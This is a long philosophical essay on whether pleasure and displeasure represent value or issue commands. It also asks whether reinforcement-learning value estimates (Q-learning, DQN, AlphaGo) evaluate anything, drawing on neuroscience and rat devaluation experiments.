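Martínez and Barlassina offer these principles as heuristics that give reliable but not infallible results, not as definitions. The principles do not cover evaluation as such, but evaluativists treat "this is good" as a kind of description, since it can be true or false. Martínez and Barlassina therefore argue that if valence is not descriptive, it cannot be evaluative either.

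### How pleasant is a warm stimulus?

Their main example is a 1976 study by the psychologist G. D. Mower. As Martínez and Barlassina describe it, Mower examined how people's judgements of a stimulus's pleasantness varied with its temperature and their own internal temperature. A warm stimulus was pleasant when the person's body was cold and unpleasant when their body was hot. The reverse was true of a cold stimulus. So you could infer almost nothing about the temperature of the stimulus or of the body from a high pleasantness rating alone.

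By contrast, people's sense of how hot or cold the stimulus was seems to have been "independent of internal body temperature", as Mower's title puts it. A later experiment, *Warm hands, cold heart*, suggests that the body's condition can affect this sense too. Eight men wore suits cooled with water at 5°C, and as their skin cooled, their hands and feet became more sensitive to warmth. But this experiment varied skin temperature, whereas Mower's title concerns the temperature inside the body.

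Martínez and Barlassina conclude that thermal pleasantness carries very little information about the world. Other research shows that it strongly influences what people do to warm up or cool down, so it carries a lot of information about behaviour. By the Informational Asymmetry Principle, it is therefore a command.

### Counting the bits

A made-up example, simpler than Mower's study, shows how much depends on what we count as "the world". Suppose an animal's body is either hot or cold, its surroundings are either hot or cold, and all four combinations are equally likely. The animal has a pleasant feeling exactly when the two differ. It approaches when the feeling is pleasant and withdraws when it is unpleasant.

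| Body | Surroundings | Feeling | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | Unpleasant | Withdraws |
| Hot | Cold | Pleasant | Approaches |
| Cold | Hot | Pleasant | Approaches |
| Cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Withdraws |

We can measure information in *bits*. One bit is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. The information that the feeling carries about something is the average amount by which knowing the feeling reduces your uncertainty about that thing.

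Before you know how the animal feels, its body is equally likely to be hot or cold, so you have 1 bit of uncertainty about the body. Learning whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant leaves hot and cold equally likely, so you still have 1 bit of uncertainty. The feeling therefore carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the body. By the same reasoning, it carries 0 bits about the surroundings.

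The body and surroundings together have four equally likely combinations, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the animal's feeling is pleasant rules out two of them and leaves 1 bit, so the feeling carries 2 − 1 = 1 bit about the pair. It also carries 1 bit about behaviour, because you can predict from it with certainty whether the animal will approach or withdraw.

If the relevant fact about the world is the temperature of the body, or of the surroundings, the comparison is 0 bits to 1, and the feeling is a pure command. If the relevant fact is how the two temperatures are related, the comparison is 1 bit to 1, and the feeling is a pushmi-pullyu representation. The principle does not determine which comparison to make.

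The result also depends on how reliably the animal acts on its feelings. Suppose that one time in ten, at random, something else makes it do the opposite. The feeling then carries only about 0.53 bits about behaviour, but still 1 bit about the pair. If the pair counts as the relevant fact, the feeling is now purely descriptive according to the principle. Cases like this are common. Martínez and Barlassina mention an exhausted marathon runner who keeps going because other motives are stronger. Yet it would be odd if exhaustion changed from a command into a description just because the runner had become more determined.

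Imperativists could avoid this by measuring the runner's inclination to stop instead of whether she stops. But then they need to identify the inclination independently of the unpleasant feeling. Otherwise, the feeling will carry perfect information about behaviour by definition.

### One property or two?

Martínez and Barlassina anticipate the suggestion that thermal pleasantness represents the combination of body temperature and surrounding temperature. They object that this property would be "glaringly disjunctive", since it would cover either a cold body in hot surroundings or a hot body in cold surroundings. They say that scientific explanations should avoid such properties, and that cognition generally works by finding unity in varied data. The command "More of this!", by contrast, has a unified content.

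An evaluativist can answer that the two halves have something in common. Warm surroundings bring a cold body towards its set temperature, and cool surroundings do the same for a hot body. This plausibly also explains why the feeling is useful. Filingeri, in *Neurophysiology of skin thermal sensations*, describes adjusting our behaviour as the most effective way to keep body temperature stable and survive in different climates.

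Imperativists might reply that this kind of unity is too easy to find, because we can group any unrelated conditions in which an action helps as "conditions in which the action helps". But "brings the body towards its set temperature" is more than a label, because it makes different predictions from the disjunction. At the start of a fever, the body's set temperature rises, so people shiver and want another blanket even though they are already warmer than usual. The set-temperature account correctly implies that a warm blanket should feel pleasant to them, whereas the disjunction implies that it should feel unpleasant because their bodies are already warm.

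So the charge of disjunctiveness is weak in the case of temperature, but this does not show that evaluativism is true. Whether a blanket is bringing someone's body towards its set temperature is a physical fact, and a state could represent that fact without representing it as *good*. To show that the state also represents it as good, an evaluativist has to appeal to what the pleasure of warmth has in common with the pleasures of food, rest and company.

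The reply is also harder to extend to other pleasures. The pleasure of winning at chess depends on what the player wants, and Martínez and Barlassina point out that valence in decision-making can also depend on how people feel about risk and how much they care about the future. By "the world" they mean the world outside the mind, as it affects the senses, which includes body temperature but not ambition or impatience. The more valence depends on the agent's mind, the less information it can carry about the world in this sense.

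In a model of learning by Juechems and Summerfield, an action is pleasant if it brings the agent closer to its goals and unpleasant if it takes the agent further away. Martínez and Barlassina read this as support for their view, imperativism, because such an agent will tend to do whatever it expects to bring it closer to its goals. But a state that registers whether an action brought the agent closer to its goals can also be correct or incorrect, so the same model could describe a mind that issues commands or one that keeps track of its progress.

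### Where does valence sit in the chain?

Martínez and Barlassina use the Processing Stage Principle to argue that valence is a command because it arises late in processing. The brain must combine information about the stimulus with information about the body before it can produce a pleasant or unpleasant feeling.

Carruthers had used evidence from the brain to argue the opposite. If valence were a command, he would expect it to involve brain areas that prepare movements or keep track of active goals. Instead, it mostly involves other areas, including the orbitofrontal cortex, which neuroscientists think represents the value of outcomes.

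Martínez and Barlassina reply that "more of this!" specifies what to do but not how to do it, so we shouldn't expect to find it among instructions for movement. It isn't an intention either, since the exhausted runner feels a demand to stop but does not intend to. They add that neuroscientists use "value" in a technical sense. In a model of choice, a hungry person might get 5 units of pleasantness from an apple and 1 from a glass of water. These numbers measure preference, and philosophers disagree about whether a preference is a kind of evaluation.

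This answers Carruthers' argument about location, but it does not show that valence is closer to behaviour than to the senses. On Carruthers' account, the brain combines valence with how likely each outcome is and how much effort it would take, then weighs the options against existing goals before forming a decision. Martínez and Barlassina give no way to measure distance along this sequence. They also acknowledge that abstract beliefs can arise far from the senses and still be descriptive, so arising late is not enough to make something a command.

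If states closer to behaviour are more like commands, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract should be a clear example of a command. But Ward argues that it isn't a representation at all. So this principle can help sort representations into kinds only after we have decided which states are representations.

### What would a theory of evaluative content have to explain?

Martínez and Barlassina say they know of no explicit theory of what gives a state evaluative content. Evaluativists have instead used general theories of representation. This leaves their view open to objection, because those theories were mostly designed for states about things such as flies and predators.

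A theory of evaluative content would have to explain why a state represents something as good, and not just as having the feature that makes it good. An animal that compares food, water, warmth and shelter suggests how this might work, since only the benefit of each option explains why the animal's choices tend to succeed. The theory would also have to specify how wide the range of comparison must be. A state that regulates only body temperature seems too narrow, while one that guides every choice an animal makes seems wide enough.

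It would also have to separate evaluations from commands. One way is to look at how many different uses a state has. The note "buy this flour" is useful mainly to someone who is going to buy flour. The label "this flour is good" can help a baker plan a menu, a shopkeeper set a price, or a rival find a better mill. The label is useful for all these different tasks because the flour is good. Artiga's beaver example is similar, since only the danger explains why all the beavers' responses were useful.

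Valence also seems to have several uses, since it affects what an animal chooses, learns to expect and pays attention to. In the case of the accident, the same unpleasantness can make people keep looking now and avoid such scenes in future. If all these uses succeed only because valence matches how good or bad things are, that is a reason to give it evaluative content. An imperativist has to find a single command that explains them equally well, and "Less of this!" explains the avoidance better than the looking.

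The theory would also need a standard for judging when pleasure is mistaken. An artificially sweetened drink can be delicious while providing almost no energy. If pleasure represents adaptive value, as Carruthers thinks, some of that pleasure is probably a mistake. If it represents what is good for the drinker more broadly, there may be no mistake, because enjoying a drink can be good in itself. An imperativist doesn't have to settle whether the pleasure is mistaken, because a command such as "More of this!" can be bad advice but can't be false.

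Finally, the theory would have to explain how evaluation leads to action. Martínez and Barlassina object that if pleasure only represented coffee as good, we would need some further attitude to make us drink more of it. Carruthers can answer that a decision-making system selects the option with the highest value, so no extra desire is needed. But he cannot say that representing coffee as good *just is* being directed to get more of it, because, as Martínez and Barlassina point out, evaluativism would then no longer differ from imperativism. An evaluation must be able to influence choice and also have content that could be wrong whatever the animal chose. The same problem arises for machines that learn by reinforcement, whose value estimates guide choice and are also forecasts that can be wrong.

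## Do the value estimates of a learning system represent value?

DQN gets its value estimates from Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate for each action in each situation. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* uses the standard notation Q(s, a) for the value of action *a* in situation *s*.

### How a value estimate forms

After each action, the program revises the number for that action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

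Here *r* is the reward just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in the next situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α controls how far the estimate moves. The amount in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence.

Suppose a program has to open two doors in a row. The first leads only to the second, and opening the second earns a reward of 10 and ends the task. The step size is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and both value estimates start at 0.

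On the first pass, opening the first door earns nothing and leads to the second door, whose estimate is still 0, so the first door's estimate stays at 0. Opening the second door earns 10, which raises its estimate to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second pass, the first door leads to a door whose estimate is now 5, so the first door's estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25. The second door's estimate rises to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5.

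| After pass | First door | Second door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many more | 9 | 10 |

The value estimate for the first door rises even though opening it never directly produces a reward. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes a similar process in animals. A situation that regularly leads to reward becomes rewarding itself, so value can spread back to the start of a chain of actions.

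These numbers look like value variables because they can be wrong and the program corrects them. After two passes, the estimate of 7.5 is too low, and the next pass halves the error. The error is larger if someone removes the reward after the estimates have settled at 9 and 10. On the next pass, the second door's estimate drops from 10 to 5, but the first door's stays at 9, because the program updates it from the second door's old estimate of 10 before reaching the point where the reward is missing. The program correctly registers which door it is at, but its estimate of what opening that door will bring is badly wrong.

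A thermostat also responds to a gap, between its reading and its setting, but it closes that gap by warming the room, whereas Q-learning closes its gap by changing the estimate. In that respect, the estimate is more like a belief than a desire, because it changes to fit the evidence.

### A learner that estimates nothing

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that seems likely to bring more reward. A simple learner of this kind has a number for each action, called a preference, and takes actions with higher preferences more often. If there are only two actions, with preferences *x* and *y*, the probability of the first is eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

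Suppose both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The learner tries the first action and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.4, the rule adds 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the preference for that action and subtracts 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the preference for the other. The preferences are now 0.2 and −0.2, which gives the rewarded action a probability of about 0.60.

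Feedback has changed what the learner does, but the preference of 0.2 doesn't predict anything. If the same action receives a reward of 1 again, its preference rises to about 0.36, and it keeps rising as long as the rewards continue. There is no correct preference for an action with a reward of 1. A Q-learner with the same step size would move its estimate for that action from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.64, and eventually settle at 1.

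Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, give an example of a learner that adjusts its policy directly. Four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. That is an excellent policy, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

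Critics reply that learning a policy still requires value. A learner that went only by immediate rewards would never favour the first of the two doors, which pays nothing. At the end of a run, REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, adjusts the probability of each action according to the total discounted reward that followed it, which is 9 for the first door and 10 for the second. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that this total is by definition an estimate of the action's value, based on a single sample. They call it "volatile" because the program discards it after use. They suspect people overlook it because so many experiments use bandit problems, in which the immediate reward and the value are the same on average.

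However, a total can record what a run earned without estimating the action's value. If a lucky run earns 9 where most runs earn 2, then 9 is accurate as a record of that run and inaccurate only as a measure of how good the action generally is. On teleosemantic theories, the total could still represent how good the action generally is, since learning from these totals works because they average out to the action's true value. But the totals are used only during learning. After training, a learner of this simple kind has only its preferences, so it chooses actions without using a value variable.

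### Does the brain store values?

Some neuroscientists think that animals often choose without using value estimates. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, argue that policy-gradient models explain several recent findings about behaviour and the brain more simply than models that learn values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, go further and model habits that don't depend on reward at all. In their model, taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it. This reproduces some well-known features of habits, such as an animal continuing to take an action after it stops wanting the outcome.

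In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people by varying how often they made a response independently of its value. The more often participants had chosen a response in training, the stronger the habit was later. This kind of habit was largely unrelated to habit as value-based measures define it.

Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain routinely assigns each item a number on a single scale of value that covers food, water and leisure. They accept that the brain can work out values when it needs to, but they think it usually has easier ways to choose. For example, a thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and a person with somewhere to go can choose the car, without putting a precise value on either.

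They argue, in part, that brain activity can correlate with value without representing it. They compare this with a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways, including size, sunlight and safety from predators. Each scout checks only three or four of these, and not very accurately, then signals its assessment to the others. Scouts recruit followers for competing sites until one site wins. Their signals correlate weakly with how good the sites are, but no bee adds up everything that matters about a site.

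Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, which many researchers associate with value, are open to a similar doubt. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, some neurons responded to the same option weakly when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. This suggests that the neurons reflected the result of a comparison rather than the values being compared. Defenders of value signals can answer that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust to the options on offer. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some later studies found more stable responses.

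There is behavioural evidence too. In an experiment by Li and Daw, people chose between two options and then saw what both would have paid. Their choices and brain activity suggested that they adjusted the two options in opposite directions, as a policy learner would. If they had been tracking each option's value separately, a good result for one would have been no reason to lower their estimate of the other. In a study by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two rewarding options was better and which of two punishing options was less bad. When they later chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one, which had been the right choice in its original pair but had a clearly lower value.

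Someone who thinks that people store values might reply that the brain scales each value to the situation where it learned that value. A value learned in one situation could then mislead people in another. This reply would defend the idea that people store values, but not the idea that these values form a common currency.

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, 2023) compared two models of how nine mice learned to collect a reward that followed a cue after a short gap. The models had the same number of adjustable parameters, and the one that directly learned a policy fitted the mice's behaviour better than the one that learned values. This is good evidence about how these mice learned this task, but the task didn't require them to compare different kinds of goods, where values should be most useful.

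*Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, a 2015 commentary on earlier work by Piantadosi and Hayden, argues that models that replace values with rules of thumb can't explain choices between dissimilar goods. Someone choosing between two apartments can compare them on price, then on size, without giving either an overall score. But a person deciding whether to give up an evening for a day's wages can't compare the two this way, because they have few features in common. People make this kind of choice, the commentary notes, whenever they exchange money for work or food. Hayden and Niv think that rules of thumb can deal with dissimilar goods too, so this part of the dispute remains open.

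The dispute is also about what would count as evidence. Hayden and Niv argue that researchers can't find a measure of value in the brain that is independent of behaviour, because they infer values from choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* offers a possible answer. It reports that the values inferred from neurons and the values inferred from choices sometimes differ, partly because other processes affect the choice after the brain has compared the values. Sceptics could still ask why the neural signal should count as the true value when the two differ.

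Hayden and Niv suggest a more direct test. If neurons represent amounts of value, their response to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml of juice should match their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe a different view, that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task and so helps to predict outcomes, including their value. They note that animals don't need it for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced.

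Even if Hayden and Niv are right, brains could still have value variables. In the *actor-critic*, one model they discuss as an alternative, the actor learns a policy without storing values for actions, and the critic learns how much reward to expect from each situation. The gap between the critic's forecast and what happens trains the actor. An animal that learned this way would store no estimate of how good each action is, but it would have a running estimate of how well things were likely to go from its current situation.

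### What is a prediction error about?

The critic's training signal is a prediction error, and well-known experiments by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues suggest the brain has something like it. A monkey received a squirt of fruit juice about a second after a light or a sound. Once the monkey was used to this, its dopamine neurons fired more at the cue but not at the juice it predicted. If juice came without the cue, they fired more at the juice. If the cue came without the juice, their firing dropped when the juice was due. As *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains, the firing reflects the difference between expected and actual value. The two-door program shows the same pattern. Once its estimates have settled, the usual reward produces an error of 0, and a missing reward produces an error of −10.

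Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that reward prediction error signals are about the content of the system's own representations. Such a signal has a descriptive content, that the system's estimate of the average reward for an action differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and a directive content, to revise the estimate accordingly. When the second door gives a reward of 10 and its estimate is 5, the content of the error signal is roughly "this estimate is 5 too low, so raise it".

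Something can be about a representation without being about its content. The blog *Common Currencies* explains the difference with a price tag. The remark that a shop printed the tag on a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not the price, while the remark that the price is lower than last week is about what the tag represents. Shea claims that the prediction error resembles the second remark, because whether the error is correct depends on what the estimate represents.

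If Shea is right, a very simple system can represent something about its own representations without having any concept of representation. His argument also supports the idea that value estimates have content, since otherwise the error signal would have nothing to be about. But a critic could say that the signal corrects the estimate without describing anything, just as a spring can close a door without describing it as open. Shea can reply that the size and sign of the error match how far the estimate is from the feedback, and that the correction succeeds because of this match. However, the spring's force also varies with how far open the door is, so the reply depends on the estimate already being a representation.

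The error also doesn't measure how far the estimate is from the truth. On the first pass after someone removes the reward, the first door's estimate is wrong by 9, but its error is 0 because it compares two of the program's own forecasts, which agree.

Coddington found that dopamine in mice seemed to set how fast the animals learned a policy, not to act as an error signal. If that is true of dopamine in general, Shea's main example from the brain may fail, but his argument still applies to programs that calculate the error explicitly.

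Shea describes a state with the content "the average reward for this action is 5". That content is about future reward, and it represents value only if reward is related to value.

### Are minds evaluative throughout?

Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, thinks a learning system's value estimates are closely connected to value. She argues that minds both represent how things are and continually assess them as better or worse. She uses *valuation* to mean a process that assigns reward and value to sensations, actions, moods and much else, depending on what the person is trying to do. Coffee has value in the morning for someone who wants a productive day, but not late at night for someone who wants to sleep. The process is mechanical, and the person need not be aware of it.

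In her view, valuation exists to help the mind select, and selection happens throughout the mind. One of her examples is binocular rivalry, in which reward affects even what people see. When each eye sees a different picture, people experience the two pictures alternately rather than as a mixture. They tend to see a picture first or for longer if experimenters have paired it with a reward, and to see it less if it has been paired with a punishment.

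Haas's other evidence comes from damage to the reward system. People are better at remembering to do something later if they will be paid for it. Parkinson's disease damages the reward system, so Haas predicts that people with the disease will be worse at remembering to do things later, and most studies find that they are.

Haas defends only the claim that valuation is very common in the mind. She considers but doesn't adopt two stronger claims, that valuation guides every kind of mental selection and that thinking depends on it. She compares her evidence to finding many white swans, which can't show that every swan is white.

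Her evidence shows that reward influences much of what the mind selects, but it is less clear that this influence always involves an assessment. Reward might simply strengthen the tendency to see one picture, just as it raised the policy learner's preference from 0 to 0.2. That picture would then dominate even if no state represented it as better. Evidence from damage to the reward system is similarly inconclusive, because such damage would disrupt learning whether the system stored values or trained a policy.

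Haas's account fits better where people change their choices before receiving any new rewards or punishments. In one of her examples, a newcomer to London is travelling from Green Park to Russell Square, and the value of taking the blue line drops because Holborn Station is under renovation. A learner with only stored preferences would keep taking the blue line until enough journeys had gone badly. If the newcomer avoids it straight away, some state seems to track how good the route now is for getting to Russell Square.

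### What does a reward of 7 mean?

The newcomer's estimate concerns something she cares about, but a program's reward is a number that someone else chose. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) conclude that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. They compare reward to the *syntax* of a language, the form of its expressions and the rules for combining them. Rewards combine into values by adding up over time and across possible outcomes. The meaning of rewards and values lies in the preferences they express, specifically which policies they rank above others.

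This explains why different numbers can mean the same thing. If the second door gave a reward of 100 instead of 10, every estimate would be ten times higher, but the ranking of policies would stay the same. Abel and Ho use the example of *reward shaping*, which adds rewards along the way to encourage a learner. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. For example, someone training for a marathon who gets a bonus for each day's improvement must also get a penalty for getting slower. Otherwise, the best plan is to slow down and improve again forever.

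In the two-door task, a designer could give a reward of 9 for opening the first door and 0 for opening the second, with a penalty of 10 for giving up in between. From the start, opening both doors would still have a total value of 9, and giving up after the first would still have a value of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But the estimate for opening the second door would settle at 0 instead of 10. Opening it would still be 10 better than giving up, which would now have a value of −10. So value estimates can show that one action is better than another by the standard the rewards set, but the size of an estimate alone doesn't show that an action is good.

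Even if rewards express preferences, a reward that depends only on the learner's latest experience, and not on its whole history, cannot express every preference. Abel and Ho report that Abel and colleagues proved this in 2021. For some ways of dividing the possible policies in a task into acceptable and unacceptable ones, no such reward function gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one.

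A preference for consistency is intelligible, but rewards that depend only on the current situation and action can't always express it. Suppose a task has two junctions in a row. The acceptable policies are to turn left at both or right at both, and the unacceptable ones are to turn left at one and right at the other. The reward for each turn can depend only on the junction and the direction. Each pair of policies includes one left turn and one right turn at each junction, so both pairs have the same total value. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both unacceptable ones.

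Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences must be like for such rewards to express them. They start with preferences between whole courses of experience, including uncertain ones, and prove that a suitable reward function exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four are standard conditions in decision theory:

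- Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- The preferences don't go round in circles.
- Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a chance of an apple to the same chance of a banana, if everything else is equal.
- If a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

The fifth condition is that when the same experience comes before two different futures, it scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience. This factor is the discount.

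Some human values may not meet these conditions. If a person can't rank justice against mercy and isn't indifferent between them, their values don't meet the first condition. Reward numbers could then represent at most part of what that person cares about.

These results also leave open whose preferences the numbers express. Bowling and colleagues cover both the learner's preferences and its designer's. DQN's rewards express a designer's preference for high scores. We could say that DQN has this preference too, since training moves its policy towards high scores, but that would be a claim about its behaviour and wouldn't show that its estimates represent high scores as good. If Abel and Ho are right about what gives rewards their meaning, even a policy learner with no value estimates could learn from a reward with the same meaning.

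### What must a state do to evaluate something?

We can also ask what a state must do inside a system to count as evaluating something. In his 2026 talk, Butlin proposes conditions on the state's inputs and outputs. He offers them as conditions for pleasant or unpleasant feelings, which must also be conscious, but they can apply to unconscious states too.

The input condition is that the state tracks how good or bad something is. Butlin allows that this may just mean tracking some ordinary descriptive property. The output condition is that the state motivates an action that implies an attitude to that thing. If the thing is an action, such as touching a bruise, a negative state should lead the system to stop or to avoid repeating it. The system should pursue or avoid a state of affairs, and approach or withdraw from an object, such as a rearing cobra. Butlin adds more tentatively that such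 a state should contribute to further thinking, not cause the action directly.

Butlin's first machine case is a network that learns from reward but never receives it as input. He quotes a slogan for this, "Models don't see reward". The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the network's connections only after the network has processed its input and produced an output. So the reward can't cause the network to evaluate that input, assuming that any evaluation has to happen during the processing.

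This doesn't apply to every system that learns from reward. In a method called algorithm distillation, a network receives a record of its earlier observations, actions and rewards, so it can connect a reward with what came before it and act differently as a result. Reward could then lead to an evaluation in the relevant sense.

A system can also evaluate things without receiving rewards at the time. AlphaGo has a value network that assesses board positions it might reach later in the game, and it does this during play, when no learning is taking place. A favourable assessment makes AlphaGo more likely to choose moves that lead to that position. Butlin asks whether this could be a valenced experience and doesn't give a final answer. But the assessment seems to meet his functional conditions, because it is about an imagined position and affects what the program does to reach or avoid it.

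Butlin is more doubtful about DQN. For each screen, DQN outputs a value for every available move, and the program takes the move with the highest. He thinks these outputs are more like feelings of motivation than pleasant or unpleasant experiences, because they come at the end of evaluating actions and don't feed into any further thinking. A high value for "left" would then be more like an urge to go left than finding something good about being on the left.

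This fits a trained DQN that has stopped learning, but during training its estimates also affect what it learns. In the two-door example, the second door's estimate of 5 raised the first door's estimate to 2.25. DQN learns in a similar way, so a high estimate for one screen makes DQN more likely to repeat the move that led there. Butlin's list of ways to act on an evaluation includes learning to pursue the current state in future. By that standard, the same number could be both an urge to make one move and an assessment of the situation that an earlier move led to. Whether it counts as an assessment depends on whether a training update is the right kind of effect, and Butlin says we need a more complete account of the output condition.

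## What do experiments on rats show about wanting without evaluating?

DQN might want points even if its estimates don't evaluate anything. The philosophers Timothy Schroeder and Nomy Arpaly explain wanting by its role in learning from reward, a role that doesn't require the learner to evaluate anything. Experiments on rats are relevant to their theory because they show how much an animal's pursuit of food depends on a stored estimate of how good the food is.

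### Desire as a source of reward

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder's reward theory holds that to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive learning from reward. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, repeats Arpaly and Schroeder's example of Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If seeing the smile makes Juan's brain release a signal that strengthens his tendency to step back, then on this theory he wants the smile, or something it shows, such as his partner's approval.

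Juan still wants approval when he is asleep and his brain isn't releasing the signal. Schroeder therefore identifies the desire with a lasting arrangement in the brain, in which representing approval would help produce the signal. Pober compares this arrangement to a light bulb, which is still there when it is off.

On this theory, the man in Quinn's radio case need not want to turn on radios, because nothing in the story implies that a playing radio is a reward for him. Pober notes that we could change the story so that turning on radios produces the reward signal and nothing else. The theory would then seem to imply that the man wants to turn them on, even if he still sees no point in it.

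Schroeder treats pleasure as an effect of the reward signal rather than the signal itself. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes. On his theory, a creature that could neither move nor feel could still want sunny days if it could represent them and learn in the right way. Critics find this hard to accept. Schroeder replies that desire is whatever actually causes the actions, feelings and thoughts we associate with it, and he thinks the evidence points to the brain's reward system.

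The theory also allows machines to have desires. In *Can Machines Have Desires?*, Tan (2019) argues that an actor-critic program could have desires whether or not it has emotions, so long as it can represent things in the way that desire requires. That condition may exclude many simple learners. DQN can learn from the game score without representing it, so it is doubtful that a representation of points drives its learning. A robot that rewarded itself when it recognised a tidy room through its camera would be a better candidate for wanting tidiness.

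The brain's prediction error depends on both the reward expected and the reward received, and Arpaly and Schroeder connect desire with the reward received. An expectation can be false, but they think the system can't be wrong about how much reward it is receiving, because its own activity determines the amount. So a desire, unlike an expectation, is never true or false.

Pober still explains desire through the reward system, but identifies it with the reward the system expects. In one example, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child. His mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, Homer didn't want that bar, although he may have wanted a taste that he falsely believed it had. Pober thinks he did want the bar. Pober also argues that a desire has to move us before we get what we want, and only the expectation comes early enough, because the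 reward comes afterwards. If Pober is right, wanting something involves an expectation of how rewarding it will be, which can be wrong. Experimenters can create cases like Homer's by changing a food after a rat has learned to work for it.

### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

In *outcome devaluation*, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unattractive without involving the lever. Adams and Dickinson used this method with hungry rats in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. The rats first learned to press the lever for sugar pellets. Some then ate pellets and were made ill by an injection of lithium chloride, while a comparison group had the pellets and the illness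 at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the comparison group. They also pressed the lever less than the comparison group when it no longer delivered anything to either group.

Withholding the pellets is essential because feedback from each disgusting pellet could otherwise have weakened the rats' tendency to press. Without pellets, both groups had the same feedback about pressing. The first group seem to have learned separately that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad, and then combined the two.

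A simple policy learner could not do this, because its preference for pressing changes only when it presses and something follows. A simple Q-learner could not do it either, because its estimate for pressing would stay where training left it. A planner such as R-Max could, because it keeps separate tables of outcomes and rewards. Suppose a press brings a pellet half the time and the animal values a pellet at 10. Pressing is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the value of a pellet falls to 2, pressing is immediately worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, even though the animal hasn't touched the lever since the change.

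### When pressing becomes a habit

Long practice can remove this sensitivity. In experiments Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses still pressed less after devaluation, but rats with 500 rewarded presses pressed about as much as rats whose food was unspoiled. Dickinson argued in 1985 that pressing is at first *goal-directed*, meaning the rat presses because of what pressing leads to, and with practice becomes a *habit*, triggered directly by the situation. One suggested reason is that a rat pressing at a high, steady rate rarely finds out what happens when it doesn't press, so it loses track of how the food depends on pressing.

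Brain damage can disrupt one kind of control while leaving the other intact. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (Killcross and Coutureau, 2003) reports that rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area near the front of the brain, were insensitive to the value of the reward even after limited training. Rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic cortex remained sensitive to it even after extended training.

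One stretch of behaviour may also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. In *Reinforcer devaluation affects within-bout responses to a greater degree than bout-initiation responses*, Reed reports six experiments on people, who responded in bursts. Devaluation affected responses within a burst more than it affected the starting of new bursts.

Overtraining doesn't always produce a habit. Colwill and Rescorla reported in 1985 that rats' responses remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training. Even when overtrained rats keep pressing after devaluation, this doesn't show that they act without evaluation. A rat would keep pressing if it had an out-of-date value for pressing, like the first door's estimate just after the reward disappeared. It would also keep pressing if it had only a tendency to press, as in the models of habits without values.

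### The rat has to taste the food again

Even moderately trained rats don't always act on a change in the food. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sugar water in a single session, then made some of them ill. Of these, only the rats that had tasted the sugar water again pressed less in a test without it. If the sugar had only become a sign of illness, the one experience of illness should have been enough to reduce pressing in the others too. The others had not yet discovered that the sugar water was now disgusting. Balleine and Dickinson call this discovery *incentive learning*. In the 1981 experiment, the rats could taste the pellets again after their first illness because the pairings were repeated.

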